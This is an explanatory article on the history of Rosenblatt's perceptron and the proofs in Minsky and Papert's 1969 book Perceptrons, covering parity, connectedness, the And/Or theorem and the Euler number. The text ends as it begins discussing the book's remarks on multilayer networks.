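# Minsky and Papert's Perceptrons: how a proof about one kind of network was read as a verdict on all neural networks

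## What was a perceptron, and what was claimed for it?

A perceptron is a network of simplified artificial neurons that learns to sort patterns into classes by adjusting the strengths of its connections when it makes a mistake. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, first described it in 1957. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what the simplest perceptrons cannot compute. Many readers took the proofs as a verdict on neural networks in general, but neural networks later became the dominant approach in artificial intelligence (AI).

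### Threshold units and layers

A perceptron's building block is the threshold unit, which descends from the model nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a set threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), with weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5. The sum is 2 when both inputs are on, 1 when only one is on, and 0 when neither is. Only 2 exceeds the threshold, so the unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are on, which is the logical function AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it would output 1 when at least one input is on, which is OR.

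If one plots the four input combinations as the corners of a square, the weights and the threshold define a straight line that separates the combinations that produce a 1 from those that produce a 0. With more inputs, the line becomes a flat surface in a space of more dimensions. A single threshold unit can divide its inputs only in this way.

In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) placed a layer of other units between such a unit and the image. His basic machine had three kinds of unit. Sensory units register light at points of an artificial retina. Association units are threshold units with fixed connections to some of those points. For example, an association unit with positive connections to two points and a negative connection to a third can have its threshold set so that it fires only when the first two are lit and the third is dark. A response unit adds up the weighted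 outputs of the association units, and training changes only these weights. Each association unit thus supplies a feature, which is a yes-or-no function of some of the input points, fixed in advance.

Writers count the layers of this machine differently, which has caused much confusion. Rosenblatt counted sets of units and called it a "three-layer" perceptron. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) counts only the association units and refers to a single layer. Counting sets of connections gives two. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants for his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), uses "single-layer" to mean one layer of modifiable connections. From here on, "layer" means a layer of adjustable weights. A single-layer perceptron is a machine in which fixed features feed one threshold unit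 whose weights are learned. A multilayer network has two or more layers of adjustable weights.

### Learning from errors

The perceptron's learning rule compares the machine's output for a pattern with the correct output and changes the weights only if the two differ. If the output is 0 and should be 1, the rule adds a fixed amount to the weight of every input that is on. If the output is 1 and should be 0, it subtracts that amount from those weights. The change in weight *i* is η(*t* − *y*)*x*ᵢ, where η is the fixed amount, *t* the correct output, *y* the actual output and *x*ᵢ the input.

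Suppose a unit with a threshold of 1.5 starts with weights of 2 and 0 and has to learn AND, with a step of 1. Three corrections are enough:

| Inputs shown | Weighted sum | Output | Correct output | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |

The second correction partly undoes the first, because both patterns involve the same weight. After the third correction, the unit gives the right output for all four combinations, so the rule makes no further changes. The threshold is fixed here to keep the arithmetic short, but in general the machine learns it too, as the weight on an extra input that is always on.

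The perceptron convergence theorem, which Rosenblatt first published in 1960, guarantees that this back-and-forth ends if some setting of the weights classifies every training pattern correctly. The rule then reaches such a setting after finitely many corrections, whatever the starting weights and the order of the patterns, as long as each pattern keeps coming back.

The proof that textbooks now give takes a few lines. Treat the threshold as a weight, and reverse the signs of every pattern whose correct output is 0. The perceptron then classifies a pattern *x* correctly whenever the weighted sum *w*·*x* is positive, and each correction adds *x* to the weights *w*. Let *w*\* be a solution, scaled to length 1, for which *w*\*·*x* is at least some positive number *g* on every pattern. Each correction raises *w*·*w*\* by at least *g*, so after *k* corrections, starting from zero weights, the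 length of *w* is at least *kg*. But a correction happens only when *w*·*x* is zero or negative, so it adds at most *R*² to the squared length of *w*, where *R* is the length of the longest pattern. After *k* corrections, the length of *w* is thus at most *R*√*k*. Both bounds can hold only if *k* is no greater than (*R*/*g*)².

When the classes lie close together, *g* is small and the upper bound on the number of corrections becomes very large. Rosenblatt derived his own bounds with a longer proof and called them "quite poor" as estimates of the actual number of steps. The theorem also doesn't guarantee correct outputs for patterns outside the training set.

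The theorem's most important condition is that a solution exists for the features the machine has. Rosenblatt proved that one can always supply enough features by giving every possible image its own association unit, but he called this uneconomical and of little practical interest. A retina of 400 points has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, a number of about 120 digits. He also proved that, given a perceptron with *N* association units and any collection of more than *N* patterns, there is at least one way of sorting the collection that no choice of weights achieves. As the collection grows, the chance that a randomly chosen sorting has a solution falls towards zero. So it was known in 1962 that a given perceptron would fail at some tasks. Rosenblatt's theorems did not establish which natural tasks were among them, or how many features of what size each would need.

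### The announcement and the machine

The public heard of the perceptron before anyone had built one. On 7 July 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, presented it to the press in Washington. According to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*, the demonstration took place at the United States Weather Bureau, where an IBM 704, a five-ton general-purpose computer, simulated the network. The simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square lay on the left or the right.

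*The machine that learned too early* (2026) records that the *New York Times* carried the story the next day on page 25, under a headline beginning "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". *The Machine That Learned*, an undated web essay, quotes the newspaper's report that the Navy expected the device to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Telling left from right is not evidence of any of these abilities except, at a stretch, seeing.

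Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had covered the perceptron with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He attributed scientists' hostility to this coverage, to the lack of mathematical rigour in his own early reports, and to a misunderstanding of his purpose. He regarded the perceptron primarily as a model of the brain and only secondarily as an invention for recognising patterns.

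The complaint about the headlines is fair, but Rosenblatt had set the tone himself. In the summer 1958 issue of his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that a machine would soon be born that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". His evidence was much narrower. He calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units tied to each of two responses, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify a figure from its training set with probability 0.92 and a new one with probability 0.85. More training would bring both probabilities to 0.887, and more units would bring them closer to 1. He added that simulations on the IBM 704 had borne out the main predictions.

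In the same article, he admitted something that fits badly with its opening. Without an experimenter to impose the right responses, the version he had analysed gradually came to give the same response to everything. He could be modest in conversation too. When an interviewer asked what the perceptron was not capable of, he answered "Love", then "Hope. Despair. Human nature, in short" (reprinted in Dobson and Mosteirin, *Perceptron*, 2025).

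The Mark I, the purpose-built hardware, had its own press demonstration on 23 June 1960, according to SNAC's *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*. Popular accounts, including *The Machine That Learned*, often merge the machine with the 1958 simulation. The web page *Mark I Perceptron* describes the machine's retina as a grid of 20 by 20 photocells. Behind the retina were 512 association units and eight response units. Olazaran adds that an association unit could take up to 40 connections from the retina, and that the machine filled a room.

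Rosenblatt's group wired the retina to the association units more or less at random, partly because they thought the brain's fine wiring was random and partly to show that learning did not depend on precise wiring. The adjustable weights were potentiometers, variable resistors like those behind volume knobs, each turned by a small electric motor. To erase what the machine had learned, an operator turned a reset switch, waited about ten minutes for the motors to stop, then did the same at a second setting.

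Hay and colleagues' operating instructions described the Mark I as a tool for studying "a limited class of perceptrons". It did well on easy material. *The machine that learned too early* reports that it distinguished squares from circles with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and the letters X and E perfectly after 20 training examples. Two years later, Rosenblatt also judged that such machines handled large letters on a plain background with reasonable efficiency, though they might need long training on large samples.

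### The limits Rosenblatt published

By 1962 Rosenblatt's claims had become much more exact, and he listed five deficiencies of the basic machine. It might need to be excessively large, might learn too slowly, depended heavily on an outside teacher, generalised poorly, and could not separate the parts of a complex scene. He attributed the problems of size and speed largely to the last two. A perceptron that had learned to tell circles from triangles in the lower half of its retina would not then tell them apart in the upper half, because the two regions activated different features.

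To illustrate the lack of analysis, he gave the extreme example of adding a million digits. A perceptron that processed the whole sequence at once would need to represent every possible sequence, and there are 10 to the power of a million of them. A machine that processed one digit at a time and kept a running total would need only about 10⁸ states.

He thought that adding layers of units, or connecting the association units to one another, could largely remove the first four deficiencies. He called the fifth the least understood. It includes the problem psychologists call figure-ground separation, which is picking out an object from its background.

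More elaborate networks raised the problem of how to train the earlier connections, from the retina to the association units. The experimenter knows what the response unit should have done, but as Rosenblatt pointed out, nobody knows what an association unit should have done. Researchers now call an association unit with adjustable incoming weights a hidden unit, meaning one whose correct output the training data do not specify. Rosenblatt proved that no deterministic rule using only local information could be guaranteed to find a solution. His counterexample was a small network in which all the weights start equal. The solution requires two association units to differ, but they always receive identical corrections and so remain the same.

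Rosenblatt assigned blame for errors to association units at random, with probabilities that favoured helpful changes. He called this "back-propagating error correction", but it is not the method now known as backpropagation. In simulations with 20 to 50 association units, it sometimes improved learning. The network became unstable when the weights in the earlier layer changed too readily.

Rosenblatt's book closes with fifteen open problems. The fourth is finding an efficient way to train the earlier connections, the thirteenth is figure-ground separation, and the fourteenth covers abstract concepts and topological relations, such as whether a figure is all in one piece. He described the first twelve as "mopping-up" operations and called the thirteenth and fourteenth the "most baffling impediments". In this list he anticipated much of what critics would later hold against perceptrons, but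 he badly underestimated the fourth problem.

### The rival approach

Symbolic AI, the main alternative, builds intelligence from programs that manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, its best-known practitioners around 1960, wrote programs that solved problems by searching through possible steps using rules of thumb. A symbolic programmer begins with an exact description of the desired performance and writes a procedure to produce it, whereas Rosenblatt started from a loosely specified network and studied what behaviour emerged. He told *The New Yorker* in 1958, as quoted by Olazaran, that specialists had to prepare problems for digital computers and in effect spoon-feed the machines.

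Rosenblatt was more conciliatory in print. He suggested that perceptron-like systems might provide the "eyes and ears" of conventional computers, whose symbols otherwise had no connection with the things they stood for, and he expected the two lines of research to merge.

Marvin Minsky worked on neural networks before he became a leading figure in symbolic AI at MIT. In the early 1950s he built SNARC, a learning machine of about 40 artificial neurons, and his 1954 doctoral thesis contained many neural networks designed for particular computations (Liu 2024, *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*). His co-author, Seymour Papert, was a mathematician who had worked in Geneva with the child psychologist Jean Piaget.

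Minsky and Papert both knew Rosenblatt's theory well. Minsky recalled in 1981 that he had at first disbelieved the claim behind the convergence theorem, and that he had "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it. Rosenblatt recommended a 1961 survey by Minsky as an entertaining statement of the views of "the loyal opposition". Papert had proposed a shorter proof of the convergence theorem, but Rosenblatt noted in his book that it contained several logical errors and that correcting them would tend to make it longer.

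## What did the book prove?

Rosenblatt had proved that any given perceptron must fail at some tasks, but his counting argument did not show which ones. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) identified several that can be described in a few words, such as deciding whether a figure is all in one piece, and proved how complicated a single-layer perceptron's features must be for it to do them. They had already published many of the proofs in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967).

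The convergence theorem guarantees that a perceptron will learn any task it can do with some setting of its weights. Minsky and Papert asked which tasks those are. Their negative results hold for any learning rule and any amount of training, because training cannot find suitable weights if none exist.

### Features and order

In the book, an image is a grid of points, each on or off, and a figure is the set of points that are on. A theory of single-layer perceptrons needs some restriction on their features. Without a restriction, a designer could choose a single feature that computes the answer to the whole task, and the output unit would only pass it on.

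Minsky and Papert wanted each feature to be easy to compute, so that the weighted sum would do the hard part of reaching a decision. They admitted that they had no general measure of "easy" and used locality instead. One version limits the number of points a feature depends on, and another limits the distance between those points. The limit on number turned out to be more fruitful and led to the book's central concept, the order of a task. The order is the smallest number *k* such that some single-layer perceptron, with features that each depend on at most *k* points, does the task correctly for every figure.

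Under this definition, a feature may be any yes-or-no function of its *k* points, and a perceptron may have any number of features. Rosenblatt's association units were threshold units, which are a narrower class, but the book does not require this. Bruce and Easdown, who later repaired one of the proofs, restate the definition in the same general form in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons* (1992). This generality makes the negative results stronger. No single-layer perceptron whose features each depend on 49 points or fewer can perform a task of order 50, regardless of how many features it has or how they are designed.

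A simpler machine shows why one might suspect that connectedness is hard for a perceptron to test. This machine accepts a figure only if all its features output 1. Minsky and Papert point out that features of three points are enough for it to test whether a figure is convex. A figure fails to be convex only if some point between two of its points lies outside the figure, so the machine needs one feature for each set of two points and a point between them.

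This machine cannot tell whether a figure is connected, however large *k* is. Two horizontal bars separated by a gap one square high and more than *k* squares long are not connected, so at least one feature must output 0 for them. That feature depends on at most *k* points, so it does not depend on at least one square in the gap. Filling in that square connects the bars, but the feature still outputs 0 and the machine wrongly rejects the figure.

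It is harder to prove that a perceptron cannot do a task, because other features can outweigh one feature's misleading output in its weighted sum. The rest of the book's negative results deal with this more flexible rule.

### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single threshold unit connected directly to the inputs cannot do it. Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the threshold *θ*. The four input combinations impose four conditions:

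- With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so 0 ≤ *θ*.
- With only the first input on, the output must be 1, so *a* > *θ*.
- With only the second input on, the output must be 1, so *b* > *θ*.
- With both inputs on, the output must be 0, so *a* + *b* ≤ *θ*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so *a* + *b* > *θ*, which contradicts the last condition. On the square of input combinations, the two corners that require a 1 are diagonally opposite, as are the two that require a 0, so no straight line separates the two pairs.

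The machine can compute XOR if it has a feature that depends on both inputs. Suppose each input has a weight of 1, and a third feature, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are on, has a weight of −2. The sum is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are on. With a threshold of 0.5, the machine computes XOR, so the order of XOR is 2.

Rosenblatt's machines had features that depended on many points, so a single unit's failure to compute XOR did not count against them. The book's serious result about parity covers the case where the number of points grows but the number each feature depends on does not.

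### Parity

Parity is the task of outputting 1 when an odd number of points are on. Minsky and Papert proved that for *n* points its order is *n*, the largest value possible, so at least one feature must depend on every point of the image.

The proof first replaces arbitrary features with masks. A mask is a feature that outputs 1 if all the points in a given set are on and 0 otherwise. Any function of *k* points equals a weighted sum of masks on those points. For example, the feature "the first point is on and the second is off" is *x*₁(1 − *x*₂), which multiplies out to *x*₁ − *x*₁*x*₂, one mask minus another. Any perceptron of order *k* can therefore be rewritten using only masks of at most *k* points without changing its output, which extends the theorem to features of every kind.

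The next step uses the fact that moving the points around does not change how many are on. So if some set of weights computes parity, the same weights still compute it after any reshuffling of the points they belong to. The proof then averages the weights over all reshufflings. For a figure with an odd number of points, every reshuffled machine has a sum above the threshold, so the average sum is also above it. For a figure with an even number, no machine's sum is above the threshold, so neither is the average. The averaged machine therefore computes parity too, and all its masks of the same size have the same weight.

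This makes the sum easy to write down. If *m* points are on, then *m* single-point masks output 1, as do *m*(*m* − 1)/2 two-point masks, one for each pair of those points, and *m*(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/6 three-point masks. In general, the number of *j*-point masks that output 1 is a polynomial in *m* of degree *j*. The machine's entire sum is therefore a polynomial in *m* alone, of degree at most *k*.

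The polynomial must be at or below the threshold when *m* = 0, above it when *m* = 1, at or below it when *m* = 2, and so on up to *m* = *n*. (If it ever equals the threshold, raising the threshold very slightly puts it strictly below.) The polynomial therefore crosses the threshold between each pair of neighbouring values, at least *n* times in all. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a threshold at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

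With three points, the weights 1 for single points, −2 for pairs and 4 for the triple compute parity with a threshold of 0.5:

| Points on | Single-point masks that output 1 | Pair masks that output 1 | Triple masks that output 1 | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 | 1 |

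Without the triple, no choice of weights can compute parity. Let *a* be the weight of each single point and *b* the weight of each pair, and let *S*(*m*) be the sum when *m* points are on. Then *S*(0) = 0, *S*(1) = *a*, *S*(2) = 2*a* + *b* and *S*(3) = 3*a* + 3*b*, so 3*S*(1) + *S*(3) and *S*(0) + 3*S*(2) both equal 6*a* + 3*b*. But parity requires *S*(1) and *S*(3) to exceed the threshold and *S*(0) and *S*(2) not to exceed it. The first total would then be more than four times the threshold and the second at most four times the threshold, so they could not be equal.

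The same idea gives a shorter proof for any number of points. If every feature ignores at least one point, then for each feature we can pair the figures that differ only at a point it ignores. One figure in each pair has an odd number of points and the other an even number, and the feature has the same value for both. Its total over all odd figures therefore equals its total over all even figures, and the same is true of the weighted sum. A machine that computed parity would have a higher total over the odd figures, so no such machine exists. The averaging proof is longer, but Minsky and Papert could also use its method on tasks where this pairing is unavailable.

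More elaborate features do not help a perceptron compute parity unless one of them depends on the whole image. Minsky and Papert noted that even a machine whose features give the parity of every smaller set of points cannot compute the parity of the full set.

The theorem concerns perfect performance, though. Without the triple, the machine in the table fails only when all three points are on, so it is right for seven of the eight figures. The corresponding machine for 20 points, with every mask except the largest, is right for all but one of 1,048,576 figures. With much smaller features a perceptron would make many more errors, but the theorem does not give the number of errors.

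### The growth of the weights

The weights 1, −2 and 4 continue with −8, 16, −32 and so on, doubling in size with each additional point. For 20 points, the mask covering all of them has a weight of −524,288, while each single point has a weight of 1.

Any choice of weights must include a number this large if the features are masks and the sum must be at least 1 higher for odd figures than for even ones. With three points, the equations above show that the weight of the triple must equal *S*(3) − 3*S*(2) + 3*S*(1) − *S*(0). This is four sums for odd figures minus four for even figures, so the weight is at least 4. With *n* points, the same calculation has 2ⁿ⁻¹ sums of each kind, so the weight of the mask covering all the points is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ in size. For 20 points this is 2¹⁹, or 524,288. The bound applies to every such machine, not only the averaged one, because only one mask covers all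 the points and averaging leaves its weight unchanged.

A perceptron that learns in steps of 1 from zero weights would therefore need at least 524,288 corrections on the one figure that has all 20 points on, since no other figure changes that weight. The convergence theorem still applies, but Minsky and Papert argued that a guarantee of eventual success means nothing by itself, since a machine with a finite number of settings could also succeed by trying them all. They thought the useful question was how much faster a perceptron learned than this search.

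Minsky and Papert also calculated that, if every weight gets the same amount of space, the weights take up more memory than a plain list of all the even figures. For 20 points, the weights take up about 21 million bits and the list about 10.5 million. A machine like the Mark I, which stored its weights as the positions of motor-driven potentiometers, would have to set them accurately over a range of about half a million to one. For some other tasks, Minsky and Papert found that the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows faster than exponentially with the number of points.

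These figures depend on the choice of masks as features, although the theorem about order does not. A machine that has the parity of the whole image as a feature needs only one weight, of 1. The growth of the weights is therefore a problem with a particular way of building the machine. It also shows that we can know a solution exists and still know little about how hard it is to store or find.

### Connectedness with features of limited diameter

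The book's introduction contains a full proof about connectedness that needs almost no mathematics. It applies to what Minsky and Papert called diameter-limited perceptrons, in which each feature depends only on points within some fixed distance of one another but can be any function of those points.

Imagine three long parallel bars, one above another. At the left end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle bar either to the top bar or to the bottom one. Another stroke does the same at the right end. There are four possible figures:

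| Figure | Left stroke joins the middle bar to | Right stroke joins the middle bar to | In one piece? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₀₀ | top | top | No, the bottom bar is loose |
| *X*₁₀ | bottom | top | Yes |
| *X*₀₁ | top | bottom | Yes |
| *X*₁₁ | bottom | bottom | No, the top bar is loose |

If the bars are several times longer than the diameter limit, no feature depends on points at both ends. For *X*₀₀, the perceptron's sum must be at or below the threshold. Moving the left stroke produces *X*₁₀, which is connected, so the features near the left end must together raise the sum above the threshold. Moving the right stroke instead produces *X*₀₁, which is also connected, so the features near the right end must do the same.

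When both strokes move, the features near the left end change exactly as they did when only the left stroke moved, because nothing else has changed in their regions. The same is true on the right. The sum for *X*₁₁ is therefore the original sum plus two increases, each of which was enough on its own to take it over the threshold. The perceptron outputs 1, even though *X*₁₁ is in two pieces. Minsky and Papert concluded that no diameter-limited perceptron can recognise connectedness.

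The argument applies beyond connectedness, whenever two distant changes each turn a "no" into a "yes" but together leave the answer at "no". Minsky and Papert showed that a diameter-limited perceptron cannot even recognise the figures with exactly one active point. Adding a point to a blank image must raise the sum above the threshold, and adding a second point far away raises it further.

Features that can combine distant points make it easy to recognise figures with exactly *M* active points, a task that has order 2 for any number *M*. If *m* points are active, a weight of 2*M* − 1 for each active point and −2 for each pair of them gives a sum of 2*Mm* − *m*². This sum falls short of *M*² by (*m* − *M*)², so it reaches *M*² only when *m* equals *M*. A proof about features limited to nearby points therefore does not establish anything about order, and connectedness needed a separate argument.

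### Connectedness with features of limited order

Suppose a feature may depend on any *k* points, however far apart. We can extend the earlier two-bar figure by stacking several full rows of squares, leaving a gap one square high between neighboring rows, and turning on some of the squares in the gaps. Two squares count as adjacent if they share an edge, so the figure is connected exactly when every gap has at least one square turned on.

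A small example shows why a perceptron of order 2 cannot always tell connected figures from disconnected ones. Suppose a figure has three gaps of four squares each. It is connected if four squares are active in one gap and one in each of the others, but disconnected if three are active in each of two gaps and none in the third. Both versions have six active squares in the gaps, six pairs of active squares within the same gap, and nine pairs in different gaps. After averaging over the symmetries of the task, the output of a perceptron of order 2 depends only on these three counts, so it must be the same for both versions.

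For the general case, Minsky and Papert proved what they called the one-in-a-box theorem. Suppose there are *b* boxes, each containing 4*b*² points, and the task is to decide whether every box has at least one active point. The order of this task is then at least *b*.

The proof follows the one for parity. Averaging within each box turns the perceptron's sum into a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the numbers of active points, *x*₁ to *x_b*. Minsky and Papert then set the number of active points in box *i* to (*t* − (2*i* − 1))², so that all these numbers depend on a single variable *t*. The first box is empty when *t* is 1, the second when *t* is 3, and so on. No box is empty when *t* is even. The largest number required is (2*b* − 1)², which fits in a box of 4*b*² points.

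As *t* runs from 0 to 2*b*, the correct answer alternates between 1 and 0, so the sum has to cross the threshold 2*b* times, which requires a polynomial of degree at least 2*b*. Substituting squares at most doubled the degree, so 2*k* is at least 2*b* and *k* is at least *b*. The gaps between the rows are the boxes, so connectedness is at least as hard as the box problem. Since *b* can be arbitrarily large on a large enough image, no fixed order is enough for connectedness on images of every size.

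The bound grows slowly with image size. With *b* gaps, the stack has 2*b* + 1 rows of 4*b*² squares, or roughly 8*b*³ squares, so *b* is about half the cube root of the number of squares. For an image of 100 by 100, the bound is about 11 points if the rows can fold back and forth to fill the image. If the rows must be straight, each has only 100 squares, and the bound is 5 points.

Yet Minsky and Papert write in the book's introduction that a perceptron for connectedness on a 100 by 100 retina needs features that each depend on "many hundreds of points". This refers to a toroidal retina, whose left edge joins its right edge and whose top joins its bottom. The larger number most likely comes from a construction in the 1967 paper that works on such a retina.

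The construction is like a long tube with two strands running along opposite sides. At each of a number of places along the tube, the strands either run straight or make a half twist around it and swap sides. The two ends of the tube then join. If the number of half twists is even, each strand meets its own beginning and they form two separate rings. If the number is odd, each strand meets the other's beginning and they form a single ring.

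So whether the figure is connected depends on the parity of the number of twists, and a perceptron that recognises connectedness on this surface can also compute parity. By the parity theorem, at least one of its features must depend on points from every place where a twist can occur. Each place takes up 12 squares, so the order is at least one twelfth of the number of squares, or about 833 for 10,000 squares.

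The construction does not carry over directly to a flat image, because the twists depend on the tube. In a note added to the 1967 paper in proof, Minsky and Papert reported that the order in the plane is at least roughly the square root of the number of squares. For a 100 by 100 image, this lower bound is roughly 100 points, far more than the one-in-a-box theorem gives and far fewer than on the torus.

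These bounds do not settle whether the Mark I could recognize connectedness on its own retina. Its association units could take up to 40 connections from 400 points, and even the rule for the torus gives an order of only about 33 for that many points. Parity over all 400 points was certainly beyond it. The connectedness theorems matter because the required order grows with the image. A designer who enlarges the image has to enlarge the features too, and cannot compensate by adding more features of the old size.

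### Combining two easy tasks

The And/Or theorem shows that a simple combination of easy tasks can be hard. In one example, the points are divided into three equal groups, *A*, *B* and *C*. Deciding whether *A* has more active points than *C* has order 1, since a weight of 1 for each point in *A* and −1 for each point in *C* is enough. Deciding whether *B* has more than *C* also has order 1. But Minsky and Papert proved that the order of deciding whether both are true grows without limit as the groups get larger.

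In outline, averaging within the three groups produces a polynomial in the three numbers of active points, *x*, *y* and *z*. This polynomial must exceed the threshold exactly when *x* > *z* and *y* > *z*. The boundary of this region is two half-planes that meet at a sharp edge. A polynomial of fixed degree can follow such a boundary only for a limited distance. If it changes sign all along one half-plane, it must also change sign where that plane continues beyond the edge, even though the correct answer there is the same on both sides.

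Bruce and Easdown found a gap in the book's proof. Minsky and Papert claimed that for any number *N*, there is a pair of order-1 tasks whose AND and OR both have order greater than *N*. Their arguments produce one pair for AND and another for OR, but don't show that a single pair works for both. Bruce and Easdown fixed this with tasks that each compare the number of active points in one block with half the block's size. They proved that for any number of such blocks, if the blocks are large enough, every chain of these tasks joined by AND and OR has order greater than *N*. The correction strengthened the theorem and did not affect the example with *A*, *B* and *C*.

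The theorem concerns two comparisons and requires no elaborate geometry. A perceptron can easily make either comparison, but it cannot compute their AND because it has to combine everything in one weighted sum. Another threshold unit could compute the AND from the two answers, but a single-layer perceptron has no second layer for such a unit.

### What perceptrons of low order can do

The book also contains many positive results, some of them surprising. Minsky and Papert showed that convexity has order at most 3. Their perceptron uses a feature for each pair of points, which outputs 1 if both points are on and their midpoint is off. Solid rectangles with sides parallel to the grid also have order at most 3, as do hollow squares, although one might expect comparing side lengths to need at least four points. Recognising the complete outline of a circle takes at most order 4, because three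 points determine a circle and a fourth can test it. Symmetry about an axis fixed in advance has order 2.

Even the diameter-limited machine can recognise triangles. It gives each corner a weight of 1 and gives a very large weight to any local pattern that a triangle could not contain, such as the loose end of a line. It accepts a figure if the total is less than 4.

Minsky and Papert warned against reading too much into these successes. The number of features grows as the number of points raised to the power of the order. The midpoint test for convexity needs about 12.5 million features on a 100 by 100 image. The thresholds are also sharp, so a little noise or a slight change in the definition of the pattern can ruin the result. Recognising a pattern in context may be much harder than recognising it alone. In the book's example, deciding whether an image consists of only one horizontal line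 across it has order 2, but deciding whether it contains such a line among other things has no bounded order.

The most informative positive result concerns the Euler number, the number of separate pieces in a figure minus the number of holes. A perceptron can compute it by counting the active points, subtracting the number of adjacent pairs of active points, and adding the number of fully active two-by-two blocks. A solid two-by-two square gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, for one piece and no hole. A ring of eight points around an empty centre gives 8 − 8 + 0 = 0, for one piece and one hole. Each feature in this calculation depends on at most four points, so testing whether the Euler number exceeds a given value has order at most 4.

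Some tasks depend only on a figure's topology, meaning how its pieces and holes fit together and not its size or shape. Minsky and Papert proved that if the order of such a task stays bounded as the image grows, the answer depends only on the figure's Euler number, which is the number of pieces minus the number of holes. A solid square has an Euler number of 1, and so does a solid square next to a ring, which has two pieces and one hole. Only the first figure is connected, so the Euler number does not determine connectedness, and the order of connectedness cannot stay bounded.

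The limit on recognising connectedness depends heavily on the range of figures. If none of the figures has a hole, the Euler number is the number of pieces, and a perceptron of order 4 can recognise connectedness on an image of any size. The stacked rows in the proof above work because two active squares in the same gap enclose a hole between them.

### Short serial programs

Minsky and Papert contrasted perceptrons with programs that examine one point at a time. The contrast is extreme for parity. A program can go through the points in order and switch between "even" and "odd" whenever it finds one that is on. It needs to store only one bit besides its current position.

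Their program for connectedness is only slightly longer. It scans the image in order until it finds the first point of the figure, then continues. Whenever it passes from an empty point to an active one, it pauses the scan and follows the figure's boundary from there. If the boundary leads to a point earlier in the scan, this part of the figure belongs to a piece the program has already found, and the scan resumes. If the boundary leads back to where the program started following it without reaching an earlier point, the program has gone around a new piece, and the figure is disconnected. If the scan reaches the end of the image, the figure is connected.

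The program stores only two positions, one for the scan and one for the boundary. On a 100 by 100 image, each position fits in 14 bits. The program examines each boundary point at most three times and every other point only once. Minsky and Papert assumed that the figure has regular boundaries and does not touch the edges of the image.

Minsky and Papert proved that one weighted sum of small features cannot decide whether a figure is connected, while a program with very little memory can do so in tens of thousands of steps. They thought it "intuitively clear" that perceptrons fail at this task because it is inherently serial, with each step depending on the result of earlier ones, but they did not prove that every fast parallel machine must fail. They hoped for a general theory of what is gained and lost by computing in parallel, and offered the perceptron as a first case simple enough to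 analyse fully.

Minsky and Papert also drew a limited practical lesson in their introduction. They said that they did not oppose machines that learn, and they expected a perceptron to do well when someone had designed its features for a task of low order. They criticized the hope that a general-purpose perceptron, with features chosen for no particular task, would succeed at tasks of high order.

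### What each theorem covers

All the negative results in *Perceptrons* concern a single weighted sum of fixed features. Minsky and Papert had conjectures about networks with a second layer of adjustable weights, but no comparable proofs.

| Result | Premises | Machines to which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold unit cannot compute XOR | The unit receives only the two inputs, separately | Single-layer perceptrons of order 1 |
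| Parity of *n* points has order *n* | The output must be right for every figure; features may be any functions of their points | All single-layer perceptrons in which no feature depends on every point |
| Parity needs a weight of at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ | Features are masks; the sum is at least 1 higher for odd figures than for even ones | Single-layer perceptrons built from masks |
| Features of limited diameter cannot decide connectedness | Figures can be several times longer than the diameter limit | All single-layer perceptrons with such features, whatever their number |
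| The order of connectedness grows without limit | Figures may have holes; the image can be as large as one likes | All single-layer perceptrons whose features stay below a fixed number of points |
| On a torus, the order of connectedness is at least a twelfth of the number of squares | Opposite edges of the image join | Single-layer perceptrons with a toroidal retina, not a flat one |
| Joining two order-1 tasks with AND or OR can give a task of unbounded order | The groups of points can be as large as one likes | All single-layer perceptrons whose features stay below a fixed number of points |
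| Topological tasks of bounded order depend only on the Euler number | The answer depends on topology alone; the image can be as large as one likes | All single-layer perceptrons whose features stay below a fixed number of points |

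## What did the authors say about networks with more layers?

The theorems in *Perceptrons* apply only to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered an opinion about networks with more layers in a short passage on pages 231 and 232 of the 1969 edition. Many readers came to believe the book had proved this opinion.

### The "sterile" passage

The passage comes from chapter 13, the book's last. According to the online reading guide *reading perceptron book*, chapters 0 to 10 cover what perceptrons can represent, chapters 11 and 12 cover learning, and chapter 13 is mostly interpretation and brief lessons for the reader.

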